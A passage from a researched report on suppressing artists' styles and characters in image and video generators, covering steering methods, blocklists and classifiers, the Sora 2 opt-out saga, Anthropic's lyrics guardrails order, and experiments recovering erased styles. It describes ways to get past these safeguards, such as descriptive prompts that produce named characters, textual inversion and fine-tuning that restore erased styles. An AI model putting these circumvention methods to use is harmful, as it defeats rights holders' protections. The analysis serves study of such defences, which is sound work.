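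*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* introduces CAPE, a method designed for artists' styles. To find Lind's style, a developer would generate a picture of a harbor in her style, a forest in her style and the same harbor in someone else's style. CAPE looks for directions that the two Lind pictures share and penalizes those that the two harbors share. It then weakens the directions for Lind's style in the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another.

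In a comparison of eight methods on seven artists, CAPE changed texture and brushwork the most. But MACE reduced the match with the artist's name by 4.88 points, compared with 3.01 for CAPE, and ESD-x changed CSD more than CAPE did. CAPE was therefore not clearly the best at suppressing styles, although it kept the requested objects recognizable slightly more often than any other method.

### Correcting the flow in newer models

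Newer generators such as FLUX.1 dev use flow matching. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the unfinished picture should move toward a finished one. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compute two extra velocities at each step, one for "a painting by" the artist and one for "a painting". The difference between them points away from the artist's style. The program measures how strongly the velocity for the user's prompt points the opposite way, toward the style, and corrects it only if that amount exceeds a threshold.

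This reduced the share of pictures for which a classifier ranked Van Gogh among its top five guesses from 22% to 10%. For Picasso, the share fell from 42% to 28%. But even before steering, the classifier never ranked the right artist first, so FLUX was apparently not imitating either painter closely. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method could suppress a style the model imitates well.

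### Adding and withdrawing an opt-out

None of these methods edits the image model's weights, but they differ in when they act.

| Method | What it changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative guidance | Noise prediction | Every step of every request |
| Concept Removal Guidance | Noise prediction | Steps where the style seems present |
| Semantic Surgery | Prompt embedding | Before generation, if the prompt matches |
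| Sparse autoencoder | Signals in the text encoder | Before generation, if the prompt matches |
| AdaVD and CARE | Cross-attention values | Every step, mainly on words close to the target |
| ActErase | Feed-forward signals | Every step, with no check on the prompt |
| CAPE | Self-attention signals | During generation, when the provider turns it on |
| Differential Vector Erasure | Velocity | Steps that move toward the style |

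A provider could add Lind to the list one day and remove her the next if she changed her mind. The model would then work as it had before, because the control does not alter it. The provider could also leave the control off for Lind's own account so that she could generate work in her own style.

Steering takes little preparation but slows generation. AdaVD took 4 seconds to prepare for ten concepts, while MACE needed about nine minutes to edit them out. But AdaVD then took 1.8 seconds per picture, compared with 0.9 for the MACE-edited model on the same type of chip. At those speeds, MACE takes less time overall after about 590 pictures, which a busy service would generate quickly. Differential Vector Erasure increased the time per picture from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps reduced this to 8.6 seconds but weakened suppression in a test on nudity.

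Steering saves little setup time compared with closed-form weight edits, which add no computation per image. Selectivity is a better reason to choose steering, because a good gate leaves unrelated requests unchanged, while a weight edit is present for every request.

### Recognizing when to steer

Semantic Surgery needs a separately chosen threshold for each kind of target to determine which requests trigger the edit. If the threshold is too low, a request for a portrait of a different Nora might trigger the edit. If the threshold is too high, a request that misspells the name as "Nora Lindd" might not.

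Prompts that describe a style are harder to detect than prompts that name the artist. In example pictures, CAPE weakened Van Gogh's look even when the prompt described his brushwork without naming him. But CAPE removes at least 60% of the target directions from every part of a picture, whether or not the style is there, so a provider would need a separate way to decide when to turn it on, or it would affect everyone's pictures. Choi and colleagues' method looks for the style in the unfinished picture. It could in principle detect an imitation when the prompt doesn't name the artist, but it still depends on a negative prompt that describes the style well.

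That is a problem for a little-known artist like Lind. As with ESD, subtracting the effect of her name does almost nothing if the model has barely learned it. The provider could use "watercolor night market with violet shadows" as the negative prompt instead, but that would also steer the model away from other people's night markets.

### Steering away from many artists at once

Subtracting a separate direction for each target can remove a shared feature more than once. Xiong and colleagues give the example of erasing both gulls and sparrows. Each direction contains general bird features, so subtracting both removes too much of what makes a bird look like a bird. Subtracting separate directions for two watercolorists who had both opted out would cause the same problem. To avoid it, Xiong and colleagues' program joins the names of the targets it detects into one phrase and subtracts a single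 direction for that phrase.

Removing directions by projection also has a limit, because each additional artist's direction the program removes leaves less of the signal. In the two-number example, removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), and removing (0, 1) as well leaves nothing. The same loss occurs in real values, which have hundreds of numbers. Wang and colleagues tested AdaVD on up to 40 concepts.

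Gates make long lists more manageable because a prompt that names one artist should trigger only that artist's removal. This probably explains why Semantic Surgery and the sparse autoencoder did so well with 100 artists. Other tests found interference even with far fewer targets. When Differential Vector Erasure removed one object, a classifier recognized the other objects 86.3% of the time, but this fell to 71.7% when it removed three.

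Computing time can grow with the list too. Differential Vector Erasure needs two extra predictions per artist at every step, which added about 11 seconds per picture for one target. If the time grew in proportion, a list of 100 artists would add about 18 minutes. Calculating the directions in advance can avoid nearly all of this extra time, but in Zhang and colleagues' nudity test it made suppression weaker and pictures worse. None of the style tests covered more than 100 artists, so they don't show that steering would work for the thousands who might opt out of a popular service.

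### Who controls the switch

As with other inference-time controls, anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch steering off.

The papers describe experiments on open-weight models, mostly Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none names a provider that uses steering to honor artists' opt-outs. A provider could be doing this without announcing it, since users see only the finished picture.

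## Filtering prompts and outputs

Providers of hosted models describe filters more openly than any other control. Filters work outside the model, so a provider can add an artist to a blocklist without retraining, editing or steering it. How much this helps the artist depends on what the filter can recognize and who can get a name onto the list.

### The checks around a hosted model

The simplest way for a hosted service to filter prompts is to search each one for names on a list and refuse the request if it finds a match. If the artist Nora Lind is on the list, the service refuses "a night market by Nora Lind". The provider can add a name in seconds, but the search can't distinguish Lind from someone else with the same name, and it misses prompts that describe her style without naming her.

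A misspelled name also gets past a simple search, but the models tested in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) generally failed to draw a famous character if the name contained even a small typo. Newer models that interpret prompts more flexibly may draw the character anyway.

In prompt rewriting, a language model edits the request before the image model receives it. It can replace Lind's name with a general description, so the user gets a watercolor night market instead of a refusal. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 image generator rewrote prompts this way, partly to avoid copyrighted content.

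A classifier is a model trained to sort material into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed". It can check a whole prompt or the finished result. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), about the company's video generator, describes classifiers that check prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. After generation, a custom-trained "reasoning monitor" also checks whether the video breaks OpenAI's content policies.

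Before releasing an image, the service can also compare its fingerprint with a store of fingerprints from protected works, such as Lind's 300 pictures.

Checking the prompt lets the provider avoid generating output it would then withhold. But only a check on the output can catch content the user didn't request.

### Copies, characters and styles

Near-copies are the easiest to catch. One simple fingerprinting method shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, giving 64 ones and zeros. A resized or slightly faded copy of Lind's painting might differ from the original in 3 places, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. A provider could block any picture that differs in fewer than 8 places and make few mistakes.

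Fingerprint matching doesn't work for characters. Suppose Lind often paints a fox who sells lanterns. If a model draws the fox running, or from behind, the light and dark squares fall in different places and the fingerprint no longer matches any of her pictures. Methods for near-verbatim copies are hard to apply to characters, according to He and colleagues, because characters can appear in many poses, sizes and variations. The provider instead needs a recognition model that has learned what the fox looks like. That is easier for Mario, who appears all over the web, than for a fox in a dozen watercolors. Even for famous characters, the recognition model that He and colleagues used, GPT-4V, was right only 82.5% of the time.

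Styles are even harder to filter because there is no particular object to look for. A new picture in Lind's style may have her violet shadows and thin white lines, which other watercolorists also paint, without repeating a figure, stall or composition from any of her pictures. The provider would have to choose a cutoff on a style similarity score, and those scores don't reliably separate imitation from coincidence.

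A fingerprint can match copies of an existing recording, but video generators mostly make new scenes, so there is often no recording to match them with. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* is therefore only partly right to compare AI video with early YouTube, which spread infringing copies of existing recordings until a lawsuit pushed it to fingerprint every upload.

### Characters that appear without being named

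Luxi He and colleagues tested how easily image models draw characters that the prompt doesn't name. They chose 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and mainly used Playground v2.5, an open-weight model. The model drew a recognizable version of about 60% of the characters when the prompt was the character's name, and still drew about 48% when the prompt was a 60-word description of the character's appearance without the name.

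Much shorter prompts also worked. The researchers ranked words by how often they appeared with a character's name in captions from the LAION-2B dataset. Prompts with five of these words worked almost as well as the 60-word description, and prompts with twenty worked better. For Mario, "videogame, plumber" was enough. Training had linked those words to pictures of Mario, presumably because many captions about videogame plumbers describe him. A user who wants an original plumber for a game could therefore get Mario without asking for him, and a filter that checks prompts for listed names would not block the request.

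DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named the characters but still generated some of them from descriptions. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite prompts for Playground using instructions extracted from DALL·E, the number of characters detected fell from 30 to 14 out of 50. It didn't fall further because rewritten prompts could still describe the character. The one for Mario omitted his name but asked for a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character generally contained more of the words most closely associated with it than those that didn't.

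The researchers then combined rewriting with negative prompts, the simple form of steering that subtracts the effect of chosen words. They put each character's name and ten associated keywords in the negative prompt. The table shows how many of the 50 characters they detected, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No control | Rewriting and negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 |
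| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.3 | 11.3 |

The pictures also kept the general features a user might want, such as a plumber or a cartoon mouse. On Playground, the score for this rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.81 out of 1. Negative prompts without rewriting were much less effective and left about 21 characters.

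These results assume that the service already knows which character to suppress. That is simple when the prompt names the character. When the prompt only describes the character, a separate program has to guess who it is first, and the researchers mostly set that problem aside. They found that adding the right name to the negative prompt more than halved the detections from long descriptions.

All 50 characters were famous, which made them easy to trigger and to recognize. A model is less likely to draw Lind's fox by accident, because few captions mention it. But a provider would also have fewer examples for building a detector, and nobody has published a list of the prompt words that lead a model to draw the fox.

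### Ten million images a day

Even an accurate filter's flags are often wrong when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a service generates 10 million images a day, and 10,000 of them imitate artists who have opted out. If its output filter catches 95% of the imitations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it will flag 9,500 imitations and 99,900 other images each day.

The filter blocks 9,500 imitations and misses 500. It also blocks 1% of the other 9,990,000 images, or 99,900, so about 9% of the 109,400 images it blocks are imitations. To raise that share to half, it would have to block about 0.1% of the other images instead of 1%, while still catching as many imitations.

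OpenAI reported that, across six categories such as violence and self-harm, Sora 2's filters caught 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 0.9% to 5.4% of harmless ones. The test prompts came from people trying to get around the rules, so the harmless videos were probably harder to judge than everyday ones, and wrong blocks may be rarer in normal use. The six categories did not include copyright or style, where it is harder to decide what to block.

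A provider can reduce wrong blocks by running a slower second check on the flagged images. If that check confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the wrong ones, the service stops 9,025 imitations a day and wrongly blocks 4,995 images, so about 64% of the final blocks are correct. The second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging the same stranger's watercolors as Lind's.

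Wrong matches are a bigger problem when filtering prompts and outputs than when cleaning a training dataset, because each one means refusing a customer. Providers therefore have a reason to make their filters less sensitive, which lets more imitations through.

The ratio of wrong to correct blocks is worse for a single artist. If two of the 10 million images imitate Lind, a classifier built only to detect her style, with the same 1% error rate, would wrongly block about 100,000 others. A name list avoids most of these errors, because people seldom type "Nora Lind" by accident. That is probably one reason the style rules companies announce refer to artists by name or status rather than to how a picture looks.

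### Studio Ghibli and the living-artist rule

In March 2025, people used the new image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o to make cartoons in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. This caused a backlash. OpenAI's rule was to refuse the style of an individual living artist but allow the broader style of a studio. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* that the block on living artists would also apply to Sora 2, and that OpenAI's demonstration of the model included the Ghibli style.

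Studios should arguably be treated differently from living artists. Hundreds of people may contribute to a studio's look, and other animators may have used that look for decades, which makes it more like a genre. This distinction is also easy to apply, since a filter only has to check whether a name belongs to a living person.

But it gives odd results. Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is alive, and the studio's look owes a great deal to him. A user who was refused Miyazaki's style could ask for Ghibli's and get something very similar. Lind would be protected if she worked under her own name and the filter recognized it, but might lose that protection if she and a friend sold their paintings as "Lantern House". Her protection would also end when she died, although the copyright in her pictures would pass to her heirs.

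### The Sora 2 opt-out

When OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing the videos, it made copyright owners responsible for opting out. It had started telling studios and talent agencies about the process over the previous week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). Seetharaman and Chmielewski of Reuters reported that company officials described the rule as a continuation of OpenAI's policy for images. Disney had already opted out by launch.

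OpenAI would not accept a request covering everything an artist or studio owned. Rights holders had to fill out a form to block specific characters or flag particular videos (*OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, Harvard Law School, 2025). Sora took the opposite default for real people, blocking videos of them unless they had given permission through a feature called cameos.

The Sora app soon filled with SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario. Some users reported that they couldn't generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader, both owned by Disney. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, took this as evidence that OpenAI was honoring opt-outs. User reports aren't a systematic test, but these are consistent with a filter that worked best for characters someone had asked OpenAI to block.

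OpenAI changed course within days. On October 3, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders finer control over their characters, similar to the permission that Sora already required for real people. In *Sora update #1*, he said they would be able to specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all", and that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed it. He also warned that some videos might get through that shouldn't. The date of the post comes from Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025).

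The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, replied the following Monday that infringing videos had proliferated since the release and that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing them. Its statement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement*, asked for "immediate and decisive action".

Altman's wording left some doubt about the new default, but most reports called it opt-in. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes a policy of blocking copyrighted material unless its owner had allowed it. For example, Sora refused the prompt "Animal Crossing gameplay", which names a Nintendo game. Many users were angry. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* quotes one who called playing with copyrighted material "the only reason this app was so fun". That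 reaction suggests why a company might be reluctant to block such material from the start.

Disney initially opted out, but in December 2025 it agreed to a three-year license that let Sora users generate videos with more than 200 of its characters. It also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement lasted about three months. EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* reported in March 2026 that Disney had withdrawn when OpenAI decided to close the app.

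Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI closed Sora because it was using a lot of scarce computing power and the company wanted to concentrate on fewer products. OpenAI did not give copyright as the reason. The web and app versions ended on April 26, 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

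OpenAI published its last detailed account of Sora's safeguards that March, shortly before the closure. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that the company blocked audio prompts meant to imitate living artists or existing works, and honored takedown requests from creators. Altman had said in October that OpenAI would work out its approach in Sora and then apply it consistently across its products. Now that the app has closed, artists can check whether OpenAI keeps that promise only by looking at its other products.

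Sora may return under another owner. In October 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a startup that plans to sell tools to filmmakers, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a summary of a report by The Information. The two sides had not settled the terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights. If it did, the opt-outs would not automatically transfer, because the blocklists and classifiers are separate from the weights. The new owner would have to copy OpenAI's filters or build its own, and rights holders might have to submit their requests again.

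### Anthropic's promise to keep its lyrics filters

OpenAI could change its Sora policy at any time, but a court order requires Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, to keep its filters against song lyrics.

Universal, Concord and ABKCO, three music publishers, sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to 500 songs. They asked for an injunction requiring the company to keep its existing "guardrails" and stop using unauthorized copies of their lyrics to train future models. At a hearing in November 2024, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the two sides agree on the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails* (2024). They reached an agreement in December, and Lee signed it as an order on January 2, 2025.

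Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to keep the guardrails on its current models and apply them consistently to new models and products. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work as long as it doesn't "materially diminish" their effectiveness. The order includes no measure of that effectiveness and no maximum number of lyrics that may get through, so it could be hard to prove that a small decline breaks the agreement.

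The complaints procedure is more precise. At any time during the case, the publishers can tell Anthropic in writing that Claude is reproducing their lyrics, in whole or in part, or creating derivative works from them. Anthropic must respond quickly, investigate, and then either explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the judge for a fast decision, and the court can enforce the agreement.

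The order does not decide whether Anthropic may train future models on the lyrics, and it contains no admission of wrongdoing by the company. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute*, Anthropic said that Claude "isn't designed to be used for copyright infringement", while the publishers called the agreement a positive step but stressed that the lawsuit was continuing.

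Lyrics are well suited to filtering. A program can store every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a song and look for those runs in the chatbot's answer. The publishers know which texts they own and can supply them. The order doesn't describe Anthropic's method, except that it covers both prompts and outputs. As with pictures, outputs that copy less are harder to match, so even a perfect filter of this kind would miss much of what the publishers now object to, including distorted versions of their lyrics and new lyrics that compete with them.

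The guardrails have since become evidence for both sides. In March 2025, Lee dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement, partly because the publishers hadn't shown that it knew of any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025). She let the publishers revise their claims, which she allowed to proceed in October. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers' allegations about the guardrails could plausibly show that Anthropic knew users were getting lyrics. A filter can therefore be used as evidence against the company that built it, although by Anthropic's account the publishers dropped these claims in April 2026.

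The publishers still say that Anthropic itself infringed, and in March 2026 they asked Lee to rule on 499 songs without a trial. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the guardrails an "after-the-fact" measure. Anthropic answered that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them, and that the person who prompts Claude is the one who infringes. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs in question.

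Lee heard the arguments on October 21, 2026, but did not rule that day. She seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On November 4, a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs, apparently from a second suit by the publishers, but allowed them to amend their complaint.

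### Who can make use of a filter

A filter needs a list of what to block and someone to complain when it fails. Large rights holders can provide both. Cartoon Brew reported that OpenAI contacted studios and talent agencies before it launched Sora 2, and that agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. The music publishers had lawyers to negotiate a complaints procedure and agents to test Claude with prompts. Disney could withhold its characters and then offer them in a billion-dollar deal.

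An illustrator like Lind has none of this, and nobody called her before the launch. Under the original Sora policy, she would have had to request a block for each character and report each infringing video herself, and she could report only those she saw. Most imitations of her work could stay in private accounts, where the provider can inspect them but she can't. If she found one and complained, the company would be under no court order to investigate or reply.

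An opt-in rule should help small artists most, because it protects people who never learn that an opt-out form exists, but a service can ask for permission only if it recognizes that something belongs to somebody. This is feasible for real people, since software can detect a face and block it by default without knowing whose it is. With a character such as a fox with a lantern, software can't tell from the picture whether the model invented it or Lind did. Unless Lind registers the fox, an opt-in rule for characters will in practice cover mainly those the provider already knows, such as Mario, whose owner could have opted out anyway.

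Providers could still make filters more useful to individual artists at little cost. They could accept one request for a whole portfolio, take fingerprints directly from the artist, and promise every complainant the kind of written answer that Anthropic must give the music publishers. They could also let any artist add their name to the blocklist after verifying their identity, with some care for other people who share the name. This would stop users from typing "Nora Lind" to get her style, but not from describing her style in the prompt.

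## Whether a suppressed style comes back

Once a developer has suppressed Lind's style, it can resurface in three ways. A user may find an input that the control doesn't cover. Someone may fine-tune the model on something else, such as photographs of a dog, and bring her style back by accident. Or someone may deliberately teach the model her style again. A return after deliberate teaching is the weakest evidence that the style had survived in the weights, because the model may have learned it from the new training pictures.

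Nearly all the experiments test concept erasure, mostly on old versions of Stable Diffusion and usually with Van Gogh as the artist. When steering or a filter suppresses a style on an open-weight model, a user only has to switch the control off to bring the style back.

### Searching for an input that still works

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three painters' styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol), one at a time. When they prompted for an erased concept by name, an image classifier found it in at most 4.4% of the pictures. They then searched for inputs that would bring it back. The most effective search was textual inversion, which leaves the edited model's weights unchanged and uses example pictures of the concept to search for a new "word", made of numbers instead of letters, that leads the model to produce something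 similar.

In another test, the original model ran the first 5 of the 50 steps used to generate an image, and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows how often the classifier detected the erased concept in each test, and how often it detected other concepts that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Prompted by name | After textual inversion | Started by the original model | Other concepts (higher is better) |
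|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

(Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy to get better at it, then shifts the original weights the opposite way.)

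After the search, the classifier recognized the concept in 71.2% of the pictures from UCE's model, compared with 78% from the unedited model, so the search undid most of UCE's work. STEREO held up much better, at 6.3%, but did more damage to other concepts. Some of its apparent robustness could come from that damage, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly. But general damage can't explain the whole difference. STEREO's model drew other concepts about 70% as often as UCE's did, and the same reduction would lower UCE's 71.2% only to about 50%.

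These accuracy figures may cover only objects, such as churches and golf balls, and not styles. According to the main text, a separate classifier scored the three painters, but according to an appendix, the figures leave them out.

### Avoiding a style and removing it

The same researchers explain the pattern by distinguishing between avoiding a concept and removing it. A model that avoids Van Gogh's style can still produce it, but no longer does so when a prompt names him. If an edit has removed the style, the model is unlikely to produce it from any input.

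UCE and ESD are classed as avoidance, and gradient ascent as removal. One sign of the difference is what the model draws in place of an erased concept. With ESD, prompts for the concept gave varied pictures, much as a blank prompt would, whereas with gradient ascent and task vectors the model tended to settle on one neighboring concept.

The distinction is useful but not sharp, because some methods appear to remove a concept in one test and only avoid it in another. The researchers cut a square from the middle of pictures of erased concepts, about a fifth of the area, and had the edited models fill it in. The task-vector model had resisted textual inversion, yet it filled in a recognizable piece of *The Starry Night*. STEREO produced little that made sense. The filled area's match with the concept's name scored 29.5 for the original model, 25.9 for the task-vector model and 22.7 for STEREO.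 The classifier still recognized the concept in more than 60% of the completed pictures for every method, but its input also included the roughly four fifths of each picture that the edited model hadn't drawn.

STEREO did less well when the original model ran the first 10 steps instead of the first 5, with the erased concept appearing in 21.2% of the finished pictures. A rough layout is apparently enough to lead the edited model to draw something it would not draw from the concept's name.

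The researchers also tried adding extra randomness during generation, without using example pictures or searching for a better prompt. They found the erased concept in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x, compared with 3.6% for ordinary prompts. However, they kept the best match from 24 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could explain the increase. The result still matters to artists because users also generate many pictures and keep the best one.

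### Van Gogh without his name

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports seven recovery tests on models that had supposedly lost Van Gogh's style. Five searched for altered prompts that would bring the style back, one learned a new word in numerical form, and one used no text.

AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against altered prompts, kept his style to at most 2% of pictures in all five prompt tests. But the style appeared in 44% of pictures with the learned word and 68% in the test without text, not far below the original model's 76%. With STEREO, it appeared in 0% of pictures for altered prompts, 4% with the learned word and 46% without text. A developer who tested only prompts would have concluded that both methods suppressed the style almost completely.

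The test without text uses inversion, which works backward from a picture to the random noise that would generate it. The edited model then generates an image from that noise. This test may overstate how much of the style is left, since a model might be able to rebuild a supplied picture without being able to create a new one in the same style.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, kept the prompt fixed and searched for a better starting noise. They recovered concepts erased with ESD 95% of the time when they began from reference pictures found online, and 61% of the time when they began from random noise. The reference pictures therefore accounted for a good part of the success, but not most of it. The experiment covered six concepts, including Van Gogh's style, and the researchers chose the best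 of 30 candidates each time.

Xiang and colleagues also propose their own erasure method, VisualErase. They took 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style, made realistic versions of the same scenes, and trained the model to turn noisy copies of the Van Gogh-style pictures into the realistic ones, with and without a prompt. None of the seven tests recovered his style afterwards. Everyday pictures got only slightly worse, with an FID of 14.7 compared with 14.0 for the original model.

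This is the best result for a style in any of these experiments, and it is evidence that avoidance and removal differ in practice. But the method's developers ran the test themselves, on one very famous painter, and outside researchers have had little time to attack the method. The model still produces good everyday pictures, but that doesn't show that the styles of other post-impressionists survived. To use the method for Lind, a developer would also need examples of her style, so she might have to hand over the pictures she wanted to keep out of training.

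### The price of a more thorough erasure

The seven-method comparison suggests that more robust erasure does more damage to other concepts. Li and colleagues measured this damage for artists' styles by erasing Van Gogh's style and then prompting for Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol. A classifier failed to detect the requested painter's style in 6% of the original model's pictures, 13% after UCE, 27% after AdvUnlearn and 37% after ESD.

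Developers face a trade-off between making a suppressed style hard to recover and preserving other painters' styles, but some methods do worse than others on both. UCE did the least harm to other painters' styles and was easy to get around. AdvUnlearn did more harm but was harder to get around by changing the prompt. ESD did the most harm of the three and was still weaker than AdvUnlearn against altered prompts in Xiang and colleagues' tests.

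Li and colleagues' own method, CeFlune, finds the parts of the network that respond most distinctively to a concept and retrains only those. It erased Van Gogh's style from every picture in this test and lost the other painters' styles in 23% of pictures. But the match between prompts for the other painters and the resulting pictures fell from 31.5 to 24.9, a larger drop than with UCE, AdvUnlearn or ESD. A style classifier can still recognize Monet's style in a picture that no longer shows what the user asked for.

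Lind might find a thorough erasure worth this cost. Another watercolorist who uses the same model to sketch ideas might disagree, especially if its only benefit was to stop people willing to run a search program.

### Return by accident

Developers and users often fine-tune models for reasons unrelated to an erased artist. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can undo an erasure. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited models on pictures of other celebrities.

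With ESD, the share of pictures in which a detector recognized the erased celebrities rose from 14% to 95%. With MACE it rose from 4% to 39%, and with UCE it stayed below 1%. In a test with the character Iron Man, the rate rose from 0% to 10% with ESD and stayed at 0% with UCE. Erased objects also sometimes appeared in response to prompts for something else. One edited and fine-tuned model drew a car, which the edit was meant to erase, when prompted for an airplane.

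The researchers explain the effect with a simplified, linear model. Erasure sets the weights to zero along the directions a concept uses, and fine-tuning then moves the weights in directions that suit the new pictures. If these directions overlap, fine-tuning changes weights that erasure had cleared.

Suppose a model has two weights and erasure has set the first to 0. Fine-tuning on new faces then moves the weights 10 units in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first weight goes from 0 to 6, even though the new faces don't include the erased one. If the direction were (0, 1), the first weight would stay at 0. In a real model with hundreds of millions of weights, fine-tuning will very likely change at least some of the cleared weights. But the proof shows only that these weights change, not that they return to their old values, so we can't use it to predict how much of a face or a style will come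 back.

*Unstable Unlearning* didn't test artists' styles, and its new training pictures were of the same general kind as what had been erased. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used pictures less related to the erased concepts. They erased Van Gogh's style or guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used each of three common fine-tuning techniques to teach the edited model to draw one particular dog from four photographs. The table shows how often the erased concept appeared before and after the dog training, with the range across techniques.

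| Method | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after | Guns, before | Guns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 6–10% | 2% | 6–24% |
| UCE | 2% | 2–6% | 8% | 10–14% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 8–10% | 0% | 10–14% |
| ResAlign | 8% | 8–10% | 4% | 4–8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32% | 34–42% | 26% | 28–32% |
| SPM | 42% | 50% | 22% | 24–30% |
| SHACE | 0% | 0–6% | 0% | 2–6% |

Van Gogh's style returned only slightly. All the Van Gogh figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test pictures per model. If so, a rise from 2% to 6% is two extra pictures, and small differences between methods mean little. The bigger problem with Forget-Me-Not and SPM is that they had largely failed to erase the style even before fine-tuning.

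The dog training sometimes also made a search for altered prompts more effective. With ESD, one kind of search recovered Van Gogh's style in 26% of cases before fine-tuning and in 58%, 32% and 28% after each of the three fine-tuning techniques. A developer could therefore test a model before release, find it acceptable, and still not know how it would respond after a customer fine-tuned it to depict a pet.

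SHACE, the researchers' own method, leaves 30 of the model's attention heads (small units that relate parts of the picture to the prompt) out of the erasure. It picks the heads that change least in ordinary fine-tuning. When prompts named Van Gogh, SHACE did about as well as UCE. In the gun test, guns returned in 34% of pictures when the erasure used all the heads, 6% when it left out SHACE's chosen heads, and 4% when it left out 30 heads chosen at random. Choosing the heads carefully helped only against searched prompts, where it reduced the rate from 42% to 16%.

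These results don't cover the accident most likely to affect Lind, in which someone fine-tunes the edited model on other watercolors. The celebrity results suggest that fine-tuning on related pictures restores more of what was erased than fine-tuning on pictures of a dog. Paintings of lanterns and wet streets would overlap with her style much as new faces overlap with an erased face, so her style might return more often than Van Gogh's did. A developer could check this fairly easily before release by fine-tuning on a few opted-in watercolorists and then prompting for her style.

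### Teaching the style again

Li and colleagues also tested whether someone could deliberately restore an erased style. They erased Van Gogh's style with six methods, then trained a LoRA adapter on each edited model, using 2,000 captioned pictures in his style that the original model had generated. They measured successful erasure by how often a classifier failed to find his style in images whose prompts asked for it.

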